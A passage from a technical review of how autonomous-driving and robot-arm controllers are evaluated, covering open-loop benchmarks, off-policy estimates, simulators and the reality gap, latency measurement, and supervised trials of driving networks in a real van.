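*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage. Before the test, software renders camera images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The network plans again from these images, and its scores count most at the positions closest to where its first plan ended. This tests whether the network can recover from a deviation, although none of the images result from its own actions. Other vehicles also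 react to the car in this version.

Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in closed-loop simulation. The two-stage score explained 80 percent of the variation in the closed-loop results, and a single-stage score explained 70 percent. Displacement error was nearly unrelated to the closed-loop results. But these planners received the exact positions of the surrounding traffic instead of camera images, so the comparison does not cover perception errors.

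*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes perception in its comparison. It uses published results for eight driving systems that other teams had tested both on NAVSIM and in closed loop in CARLA. The systems' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90. Across seven systems, displacement error had no significant relation to closed-loop results.

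The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM and ranked third there overall, but ranked fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which the CARLA test penalises. Across the eight systems, NAVSIM's progress measure predicted the CARLA score better than its collision measure did (0.83 against 0.45). A good NAVSIM score may therefore predict route completion better than safety. However, the sample is small, and the systems differed in size and sensors as well as method.

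Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo in which prediction error and closed-loop failures fell together as the developers added data and computing power. This relationship held only between networks of the same type, much as in Cowling's results.

A correlation between rankings does not show how often any of the systems fails. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading networks on turns at junctions. The networks planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully on NAVSIM but completed 9 to 68 percent in closed-loop simulators, even though the closed-loop test had the looser pass rule.

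Part of the explanation is that NAVSIM starts from positions a human driver reached, or from rendered positions nearby. Gao and colleagues measured how one network, called garage, planned inside junctions. Its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 percent of images when the car was where the human had been, and in 12 percent when the network was driving.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating NAVSIM scores as indirect evidence and combining them with a closed-loop test in which traffic reacts to the vehicle.

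### Estimating the outcome of a whole run

Off-policy evaluation goes further and tries to estimate a controller's total reward over whole runs from recordings of someone else's actions. One method gives each recorded run a weight. Write $\mu(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the same probability under the new controller. A run of $T$ steps gets the importance weight

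$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate for $n$ runs with total rewards $G_i$ is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i .$$

The estimate gives more weight to recorded runs that are more typical of the new controller than of the demonstrator. It doesn't require a model of the car or the traffic, because both respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the new controller chose it. The estimate is correct on average if the demonstrator has some chance of taking any action that the new controller might take.

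But the weights become extreme over long runs. If the new controller is 10 percent more likely than the demonstrator to take each recorded action, every ratio is 1.1. After 200 steps, or 10 seconds at 20 steps a second, the weight is $1.1^{200}$, about 190 million. With a ratio of 0.9 at every step, it would be less than one billionth. If one run in a thousand has a weight of 190 million and the others have weights near 1, the estimate depends almost entirely on that one run.

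The number of recordings needed grows just as fast. If the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 0.3, its square averages about 1.1, so the variance of the weights after 200 steps is also about 190 million. The weights should average 1, but developers would need about 19 billion recorded runs to estimate even this average with a standard error of 0.1. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the result.

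Human demonstrators also don't supply their probabilities, so developers must estimate $\mu$, and the errors in these estimates multiply too. A controller that outputs one exact steering angle in each situation will practically never match the recorded angle, so its weights will be zero. A more basic problem for safety is that the estimate is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so if no recorded run contains a collision, the estimated collision rate is zero for every controller.

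Fitted value estimates avoid the long product. Developers train a critic $Q(s,a)$ as in offline reinforcement learning, but keep the controller that chooses the later actions fixed. They then estimate the controller's performance by averaging $Q$ over the recorded starting situations, using the first action the controller would choose in each.

This method depends on coverage, meaning that the recordings must include the situations the controller would reach and the actions it would take in them. If all the drivers braked early for stationary cars, the recordings don't show what happens when a driver brakes late. The estimated value of braking late is then a guess, and training carries that guess back into the estimates for earlier situations. If each of the critic's training targets can be wrong by one point and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the final estimate can be wrong by as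 much as $1/(1-0.99)=100$ points.

The controller is fixed during scoring, so training can't push it toward overvalued actions. But developers who score a hundred controllers and choose the one with the highest estimated value are likely to pick one that the method has overestimated.

Aich and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied off-policy evaluation on simple problems and have yet to adapt it to driving environments as complex as CARLA. For robot arms, Cowling cites a related 2019 method, off-policy classification, which predicted the relative performance of grasping controllers on real hardware. Relative performance can help a developer choose which controller to test next, but it does not give the failure rate that a safety case needs.

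## Testing in simulation

A simulator lets engineers run a controller in closed loop without risking injury. They can repeat a dangerous situation exactly, run thousands of scenes in parallel and rerun them all after every update. How far they can trust the results depends on how well the simulator models the surroundings, the sensors and the machine.

### What a simulator calculates

AlpaSim is an open-source driving simulator from NVIDIA, which gives each part of the work to a separate program. Together the programs repeat a cycle:

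1. A renderer produces the images that the car's cameras would record from its current position.
2. The driving network under test receives the images and plans a path.
3. A tracking controller turns the path into steering and speed commands.
4. A physics model calculates how the car moves.
5. A traffic model moves the other road users.

An arm simulator also has to calculate contact forces. Whether a grasp holds depends on the object's weight, friction and stiffness, which are hard to measure for every object in a kitchen.

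A simulation can also miss the effects of slow computation if the simulated world waits for the network to finish. AlpaSim can add artificial delays. In a competition that uses AlpaSim, KE:SAI and its partners request a new plan every 0.1 seconds and limit the network to 16 gibibytes of graphics memory.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the real machine. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems it causes. If the simulation is easier than reality, the controller passes tests that it would fail in use, which gives its developers false confidence. If the simulation produces failures that would not happen in reality, the developers spend time on faults in the simulator.

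*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a low-cost robot arm, compares the same attempts in simulation and on the real arm. In 57 cases the controller succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, and in 10 cases the reverse happened. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One of them, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily push it out of place.

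Few studies publish such paired outcomes. More often, researchers compare success rates using two numbers, which *SimFoundry* (2026), a system for generating simulated scenes, defines. The Pearson correlation is 1 if simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the controllers. With $R_i$ as the real success rate of controller $i$,

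$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;v_{ij}\,\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert ,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks controllers $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three controllers succeed in 80, 60 and 50 percent of real attempts and in 40, 20 and 25 percent of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the order of the second and third, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is $(0+0.1+0.1)/3$, or about 0.07. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.84. Both numbers look fairly good, although the simulated rates are at most half the real ones.

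Several arm simulators do well on these measures. *Tacinf* (2026), which includes simulated touch sensing, reports a correlation of 0.998 and an MMRV of 0.010 for eight controllers. It quotes a correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 for SimFoundry, over seven tasks and five families of controller. But a high correlation is easier to reach when some controllers fail every time, and Tacinf's falls to 0.961 without the two that did.

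Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) compared one controller's simulated and real success rates across tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation, but 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The controller did poorly on those three tasks in simulation.

These figures support using a simulator to choose between clearly different controllers. But they measure task success, so a simulator with a high correlation could still mispredict spills or excessive force.

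### Hand-built worlds

In a hand-built simulator, developers model the roads, buildings and vehicles, and a physics engine calculates how things move. CARLA, the driving simulator from the previous section, works this way. Engineers can put the car anywhere, change the weather and stage any collision. But developers have to create every object, and people and soft objects are hard to model. The artificial images are also a distribution shift for a controller trained on real camera recordings, so some of its failures in CARLA might not happen on real roads.

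CARLA's physics can also be wrong. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, compared simulated J-turns with two performed by a real car. In a J-turn, the car drives backwards, spins 180 degrees and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. The simulated figures are averages over successful turns.

| Measurement | First real turn | Second real turn | CARLA |
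|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak turning rate | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The real car drove more slowly, which explains much of the difference in turning rate. Speed cannot explain the last two rows. The car in CARLA accelerated harder sideways, so it should have leaned more, but it leaned about a tenth as much as the real car. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. On this evidence, CARLA could help predict whether the car turns around, but not whether it rolls over.

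### Worlds rebuilt from recordings

AlpaSim builds its scenes from recordings of real drives instead of by hand. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images, then renders views from positions the original car never occupied. These views look much more like real camera images than hand-built scenery does, but the reconstruction is accurate only near the recorded path. *Argus* (2026), a paper on a driving network tested in AlpaSim, reports that the simulator therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of that path. The scenes last about 20 seconds in one part of the competition and 5.5 seconds in the other.

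The other road users in a simulation may also be unable to react to the car being tested, as in the first version of NAVSIM. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, a vehicle behind may run into it.

Developers can also tune a controller to the test. The Lao Siji team used scores on one set of simulated scenes to choose its training method and even the random seed of the version it submitted. To guard against such tuning, the competition ranks entries on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. This exposes a controller that works well only on the scenes used in development, but not one that benefits from an error present in every reconstructed scene.

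In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of them, using rollouts that NVIDIA says came from AlpaSim. They took 138 real drives through intersections and 75 on curved roads, all with the same driving controller, and ran that controller again in a reconstruction of each drive. The smallest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre both had correlations above 0.9 between simulation and reality.

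They then used the simulator to estimate the real averages from fewer drives. With $F_i$ as the measurement in real drive $i$, $G_i$ as the simulated result for the same drive, and $G'_j$ as the result in one of $k$ extra simulated scenes, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. If the simulator always overstates the distance by 2 metres, the error enters the two sums with opposite signs and cancels. What matters is whether the simulator knows which scenes are tighter than others.

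Adding 781 simulated intersections reduced the variance of the estimated smallest distance by 83 percent. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives instead of 138. The simulated scenes have to come from the same mix of conditions as the real ones, or using them to correct the estimate introduces a new error.

This was a favourable test because the recordings came from the same controller that Luo and colleagues then simulated. The simulated controller probably stayed close to the recorded paths, where the reconstruction is most accurate. Because they tested only one controller, they could not show whether AlpaSim ranks different controllers correctly. They also measured average distances in driving, not collision rates, and they warn that averages may miss rare but serious failures.

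Their result was much worse for a four-legged robot whose controller had learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 pairs of simulated and real runs, the simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed had a correlation of only 0.07, so the simulator was almost no help in predicting the real errors.

Reconstruction also works for robot arms. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt the workspace for two tasks in simulation and compared three controllers on each. The simulator ranked them correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones, whereas SO-101 Bench found that simulated rates were too high. Developers therefore cannot correct for the reality gap by subtracting a standard amount.

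### Worlds predicted by a network

A video model can replace both the scenery and the physics engine. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo on robot recordings. The model receives the current images from four cameras and the movements the controller has planned, and generates the images that should follow. The controller plans again from those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

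The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model trained on teleoperated demonstrations. The tests covered five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real-world attempts. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team also tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to add a toy, change the background or replace the object the robot had to move, then built the same scenes in reality. For the best controller, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more, and a new object most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. With new objects, all the controllers did so badly that Veo could hardly distinguish them. The videos showed one reason for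 the failures. A robot told to pick up a pink brush reached for a more familiar banana instead.

Contact with small objects remains difficult for video models to simulate, and in one generated video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. A video model trained on mostly successful demonstrations may also have too few accidents in its training data to predict them well.

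*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested another learned simulator with four kinds of imitation controller, including ACT and π0.5, at several stages of training. Simulated performance correlated strongly with real performance on all four tasks, which included rope routing and sweeping a pile, although a bias remained. If one controller does much better than another in this simulator, it probably does better in reality too.

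*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) simulates driving without images. The first part of a driving network normally turns camera images into a latent representation, a set of numbers that the rest of the network uses to plan. FlowSim predicts these numbers directly from the previous ones, the map, the car's movement and the positions of other road users, and the planner then uses them as usual.

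Wu and colleagues tested FlowSim by comparing the path a driving network planned from simulated input with the path the same network planned from real images. For the network UniAD, they used 3,858 images from 150 recorded scenes. When predicting half a second ahead, paths planned from FlowSim's input differed from those planned from real images by 0.53 metres on average, compared with 0.30 metres for the video generator DreamForge. At four seconds, the difference was 0.66 metres for FlowSim and 0.99 metres for DreamForge, because DreamForge's errors had accumulated. FlowSim needed 0.04 seconds per prediction, while DreamForge took between 92 and 726 seconds.

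These figures measure agreement in planned paths, not success or collisions. FlowSim received the recorded positions of the other road users, and its only closed-loop run was a 5.5-second demonstration with no real drive for comparison. Developers must train a new FlowSim for each driving network. FlowSim learns how the network's perception responds to recorded images, so it may miss perception failures in scenes unlike the recorded ones.

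### What 235 driving studies checked

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the literature from 2018 onward and found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 179 try to reduce it and 56 only measure it. Realistic scenarios and road users are a target in 109 studies, sensors and perception in 105, the tested car's own behaviour or dynamics in 62, and its estimate of its own position in 7. Some studies have more than one target.

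Almost all of the studies (222) report some kind of validation or measurement. Of these, 132 make a direct or matched comparison of simulation with reality, and 130 measure how well a system performs its task. But the real data in the comparison is often a recording, which can be used to check the simulated images but not closed-loop driving. Eighty-nine studies did not test a driving system.

Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measurements into four families:

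| Family | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only 3 report measurements from all four. This makes it hard to connect an error in the simulator with a wrong test result. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can affect whether it brakes soon enough. Even studies that measure both simulator errors and wrong test results do not necessarily show that one causes the other.

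Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality, then reporting how often the controller passes only in simulation and how often it passes only in reality. SO-101 Bench does this for a robot arm. For a safety decision, the most important number is how often the controller passes in simulation but fails in reality.

### Searching for failures

A good controller rarely fails in ordinary scenes, so engineers also look for failures deliberately. They can list the conditions that matter, such as friction and traffic density, divide each into levels, and record which combinations they have tested. Six conditions with four levels each give 4,096 combinations. Testing every level at least once takes far fewer runs, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions combine, such as rain and high speed.

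In adversarial search, software changes the scene to make a failure more likely. For example, it can train a nearby vehicle to provoke collisions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which this reduced the testing effort by orders of magnitude. As with SafeStage's deliberate traps, the share of tests that end in failure does not measure how often the controller would fail in ordinary use. The search may also find errors in the simulator instead of faults in the controller.

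Running the same scene in a second simulator can expose some of these errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe MultiSim, which searches for failures across several simulators. But two simulators can share a mistake, so a failure in both does not prove that a real car would fail.

For arms, Choromanski and colleagues used Veo for red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to provoke unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of images and instructions, and a language model kept only those that met three conditions:

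- The scene contained a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass.
- Recognising the danger required both the image and the instruction.
- Something was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up, or a person was in the workspace.

They excluded plainly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach on a computer, because a filter could reject those without running the controller.

In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. A video model can therefore reveal real hazards before anyone is at risk, but these two examples do not establish how many hazards it misses.

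### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran a coverage test on G-Maneuver, the controller they used for simulated J-turns. G-Maneuver sets a fixed command for each of five phases, such as reversing and counter-steering, and the conditions for switching between them. An earlier study had reported 90.11 percent success.

Agents based on large language models revised the controller's commands after each simulated attempt, over 100 iterations on dry asphalt from one starting state. Because the controller did not learn from recorded driving, the results are evidence about how to test a controller, and only indirectly about controllers trained on recordings.

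The new test combined six settings:

- four kinds of weather, with a friction coefficient between 0.6 in rain and 0.9 in clear weather
- four waiting times between placing the car in the scene and starting the turn, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds
- four reverse speeds at which the car starts to steer, from 6 to 18 metres per second
- three changes of heading at which it starts to counter-steer, from 75 to 105 degrees
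- day or night
- three lengths of driving after the turn

There were 1,152 trials in CARLA. To pass, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees and have almost stopped spinning and sliding by the end. It completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7 percent) and passed in 195 (16.9 percent of all trials). It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271.

Weather and starting state account for only part of the fall from 90 to 17 percent, because the test also changed the controller's own switching points. Six of the 12 combinations of reverse speed and heading never passed, while the best passed in 56.2 percent of trials. No trial with a 0.5-second wait passed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after CARLA placed it on the road. A real car does not start that way, so these failures may be false alarms. Without them, the best combination passed in 54 of 72 trials,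 or 75 percent.

Friction does not explain the remaining failures well, because the car passed slightly more often in rain (22.6 percent) than in clear weather (20.1 percent). It passed only 4.9 percent of the fog trials, but in those trials it was already rolling when the turn began, so fog may not have caused the low pass rate. The time of day and the length of driving afterwards made almost no difference, so the 1,152 trials amount to 192 substantially different conditions, each repeated six times.

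The results also depended on the pass rule. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted rotation after the controller had finished. Under that score, the best combination was a reverse speed of 18 metres per second with counter-steering at 105 degrees, which succeeded 54.2 percent of the time. The same combination never passed under the stricter rule. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

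Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tested whether a search could map the safe conditions with fewer trials. The search began with the extreme values, narrowed the gap between any pass and failure on the same line, sampled the middle and then explored around each pass. Using 631 of the 1,152 results, it found 181 of the 195 passes. It missed two small groups of passes at high speed, and a search for rare failures could miss small groups of failures in the same way.

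The team tried the turn with a real car only where the CARLA simulation had predicted that the car could complete it safely. Both real turns came within 10 degrees of 180. These two successes are weak evidence that the simulation's predictions of safe turns are correct in that region, but they don't show how many of the simulated failures would happen on a real road.

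## What tests on the real hardware show

Some faults appear only when a controller runs on the machine's own sensors and computer. For example, a camera may cover too little of the road, or a plan may arrive too late to be useful. Engineers look for such faults by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages.

### From software tests to supervised driving

| Test | Real | Simulated or replayed |
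|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's software, usually on an office computer or server | Onboard computer, sensors, machine and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer, sometimes with other parts such as the steering unit | Sensor readings, the machine's motion and the surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, moving on a test track | Some of the surroundings, such as other cars or pedestrians |
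| Supervised driving | Everything, with a safety driver ready to take over | Nothing |

A hardware-in-the-loop test shows whether the network fits in the onboard computer's memory and produces its outputs on time. If the inputs are recordings, the outputs don't affect later inputs, so the test can check timing but not how well the network drives. If a simulator supplies the inputs, it has to run in real time, or the timing results mean little.

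In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car might brake on an empty track for a pedestrian that software has inserted into its camera images. The tyres, brakes and road surface are real, but nobody is in the car's path. Engineers can test robot arms in similar stages, first connecting the arm's computer to a simulated arm, then running the real arm in an empty cell with simulated objects or people, and finally letting it work while someone stands by the emergency stop.

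Developers also run controllers in shadow mode, where the network plans from live sensor readings while a person drives. This tests the sensors and computer in real conditions, but the network's plans do not move the car, as in held-out scoring.

### Simulators that stop the clock

Many simulators pause simulated time while the network computes, then apply its output to the same moment as the input image, whether the computation took 20 milliseconds or two seconds. The standard version of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, works this way, so a slow network can score as well as a fast one.

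On real hardware, the machine keeps moving. In 300 milliseconds, a model car travelling at 0.15 metres per second covers 4.5 centimetres, and a full-size car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 4.5 metres, about its own length.

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay by holding back their network's commands while the simulation kept running. They drove the 220 routes three times at each delay.

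| Delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Successful routes (out of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard test) | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

The network took 110 milliseconds per decision on two data-centre processors, so the 100-millisecond row is a better guide to its performance than the standard score. The longer delays also made the network act less often, because it began each decision only after the previous command had taken effect. With a one-second delay, it decided once a second, and the car kept its old steering, throttle and brake settings in between.

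Holding an old command is risky because the resulting error grows with the square of the time. If the acceleration is wrong by $\Delta a$ for a time $t$, the position is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,t^2 .$$

An acceleration error of 2 metres per second squared puts the car 25 centimetres out of place after half a second and 1 metre after one second.

A tracking controller, like the one in KE:SAI's system, reduces this risk because it keeps correcting the car's course between plans. An old path can still be useful if the road has not changed, but it cannot account for a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image.

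In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that old commands led to far more collisions than old images in the CARLA simulator. They gave a network called SimLingo 500 milliseconds per plan, less than the 600 or so it needed, and held the last command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. In another test, they froze the camera images for up to one or three seconds at a time but let networks keep replanning from the car's current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal.

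### More than the network's computing time

The delay that matters in use is end-to-end latency, the time from capturing a sensor reading to having the plan or command based on it. It includes transferring and decoding images, waiting for other cameras, running the network and sending the result. Jitter is the variation in this latency from one cycle to the next.

The network can account for very little of the delay between a camera image and the motor's response. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a miniature car that sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which ran the driving network and sent commands back. The median time from image to motor was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the network typically took only 2.5 milliseconds. The 95th percentile was 119 milliseconds and the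 longest time was 308 milliseconds, mainly because of Wi-Fi delays.

The gap between images sometimes reached a second. A watchdog in the car's firmware sets the target speed to zero if no new command arrives for 500 milliseconds. The watchdog triggered during the longest gap, and the car coasted until the images resumed. In 12 sessions totalling 12 minutes, the car never collided or needed an operator to intervene.

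But the car drove at only 0.15 metres per second, so it covered 7.5 centimetres before the watchdog acted. At 15 metres per second, a car with the same watchdog would travel 7.5 metres before the watchdog acted and then still have to stop.

Couto and colleagues tested longer delays only in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The simulated car never left its route with a constant delay of up to 300 milliseconds in the camera images, but on the most sensitive route its average distance from the intended path grew from 2.5 centimetres to 11 or 12. They tested neither sudden bursts of delay nor delays in sending commands, which were the most variable part of the real car's latency.

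Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) argue in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* that the longest delays often determine whether a racing car stays stable. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of delays, or at least the 95th and 99th percentiles. Their paper has no new measurements, but the miniature car illustrates the point, since one image in 20 took at least twice the median time.

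### A van with too narrow a camera

Huang and colleagues also tested published driving networks in a full-size electric van at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their procedure, TRIAGE, sorts problems by what could fix them. If the cameras miss necessary information, the van needs other cameras or another network. If the network's plans arrive too late, the van needs faster computing or a different way of using the plans. Fine-tuning can help only when the problem is unfamiliar surroundings or driving habits.

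The van's factory front camera has a field of view of 24.7 degrees, which covers a width of 4.4 metres at a distance of 10 metres. The camera-based networks required at least 64 degrees, which covers 12.5 metres at the same distance. The team therefore added a wide-angle front camera and converted its images to the 64-degree view. Two more cameras provided the side views that some networks required.

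To test the effect of the narrow view, the team ran five networks on both views while a person drove. All five networks' plans differed more between the two views on turns than on straight road. One network, DriveVA, predicted the van's position two seconds ahead, and on turns it was off by 2.60 metres with the factory camera and 0.97 metres with the added one.

This comparison includes only 22 moments from turns. The factory camera was also overexposed for much of the drive, so its narrow view may not explain the whole difference.

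### Latency in the laboratory and on board

The van's tracking controller adjusts steering and speed every 10 milliseconds. None of the camera-based networks can plan that quickly, so the controller follows the most recent plan until a new one arrives. Huang and colleagues required each network to finish 95 percent of its plans within 1.2 seconds of when the plan's newest image was captured.

The first three columns of figures give the network's median computing time, in seconds. The last gives the 95th percentile of the end-to-end latency.

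| Network | Laboratory | On board, nothing else running | On board, standard software running | On board, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 0.07 | – | – | 0.77 |
| Latent-WAM | – | – | – | 0.88 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.204 |
| DriveVA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| WAM-Flow | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2.66 | – |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 4.53 | 2.10 |

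The laboratory and the van had the same model of graphics processor, but three of the five networks timed in both places ran more than 10 percent slower in the van, even with nothing else running. When the team started the van's standard software, three networks took longer than 1.2 seconds. Most of the added delay came from three display programs that competed for the computer's main processor. With those programs closed, WAM-Flow took a median of 1.207 seconds, which was still slow enough to rule it out.

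The end-to-end test ran with the cameras, recording and tracking controller active. DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan and almost another half-second to prepare the images and process the result. LTF, a small network that uses three cameras, took about 0.06 seconds to compute. Most of its latency came from waiting for the last image, so a faster processor would hardly have reduced it. Fine-tuning does not reduce latency either. In the team's laboratory tests, a fine-tuned version of ReCogDrive ran 13 percent slower than the original because the training had added components.

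The plan in use is usually based on an older image than the latency alone suggests. When each DriveVA plan arrived, its image was 1.5 seconds old, and the plan stayed in use for another 1.5 seconds until the next one arrived. The image's age therefore ranged from 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the measured median was 2.26 seconds, close to the expected 2.25.

DriveVA and ReCogDrive would both have passed a test of computing time alone. When latency was measured end to end, every DriveVA plan missed the deadline. ReCogDrive's 95th-percentile latency was only 4 milliseconds over the deadline, and 38 of its 562 plans (about 7 percent) were late.

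### Who finished the 143 metres

The team then let the networks drive a 143-metre route on an access road, which ran straight for about 65 metres before a right turn. The speed limit was 4 metres per second (14 km/h). A safety driver kept a foot over the brake, and any intervention ended the trip, except braking to a stop in the last five metres.

The table includes each network's score on NAVSIM, the driving benchmark described earlier. Plan age is the median age of the newest image used to compute the current plan.

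| Network | NAVSIM score | Plan age | Trips completed | Distance at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | – | 0 of 5 | 19.5 to 124.0 m |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | – | 0 of 5 | 41.5 to 82.0 m |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 1.48 s | 4 of 5 | 133.9 m |
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | – |
| Latent-WAM | – | – | 5 of 5 | – |
| LTF, plans delayed by 0.5 s | – | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | – |
| LTF, plans delayed by 1 s | – | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | – |
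| LTF, plans delayed by 2 s | – | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | 116.4 m, 59.3 m |
| LTF, side cameras blacked out | – | 0.82 s | 0 of 2 | 46.2 m, 48.0 m |
| LTF, fine-tuned on local driving | – | 0.83 s | 0 of 2 | 70.8 m, 73.2 m |

The network with the lowest benchmark score finished every trip, while the two with the highest scores finished none. Maghsoumi and Fallah call this kind of reversal a performance flip. TRIAGE selected DriveVLA-W0, which had the highest score among the networks that met the camera and latency requirements. DriveVLA-W0 completed four of its five trips, enough to pass the team's acceptance rule, but the safety driver noted that it ran close to the edge of the road even on those four. LTF stayed farther from the edge, but the rule did not take this into account.

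The latency test agreed with the result on the road for all five networks, but this does not prove that latency caused the failures. ReCogDrive's 4 milliseconds are far too little to explain five failed trips. Delay alone may not explain DriveVA's failures either, since LTF finished all three trips with a plan age of 2.34 seconds, slightly more than DriveVA's median of 2.26 seconds in separate tests on another route.

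In those separate tests, DriveVA drove at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the safety driver took over seven times in about 13 minutes. A judge who did not know which method of using the plans was active then attributed four takeovers to bad plans, two to outside causes and one to an old command. The old command came from a run in which the van held each command until the next plan arrived.

The trials with added delay are better evidence about latency because the network stayed the same. LTF drove smoothly with an extra half-second of delay, but with an extra second the steering wheel moved in jerky steps. With two extra seconds, the wheel swung further and further, up to 220 degrees, and the van left its lane on both trips. Each plan covered only four seconds and often ran out before the next one arrived, so the controller spent 44 percent of the time holding the last command of an expired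 plan.

On this route, the 1.2-second deadline was therefore stricter than LTF needed. By the time a plan is 2.34 seconds old, a vehicle has moved about 9 metres at 4 metres per second, but 35 metres at 15 metres per second. The result does not show that such delays are acceptable at higher speeds or in traffic.

Before the trips with the side cameras blacked out, the team checked LTF's plans in shadow mode. In the turn, the typical plan ended 0.77 metres from the driver's path, almost the same as with all three cameras (0.73 metres). But when LTF took control, the van drifted out of its lane on the straight both times. The black images may have disrupted the network as well as removing information, but the shadow test did not predict either problem.

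### Better on recordings, worse on the road

The team also tested whether fine-tuning on local driving would improve LTF. They chose LTF because the original version had completed all its trips, so they could attribute any new failure to the fine-tuning.

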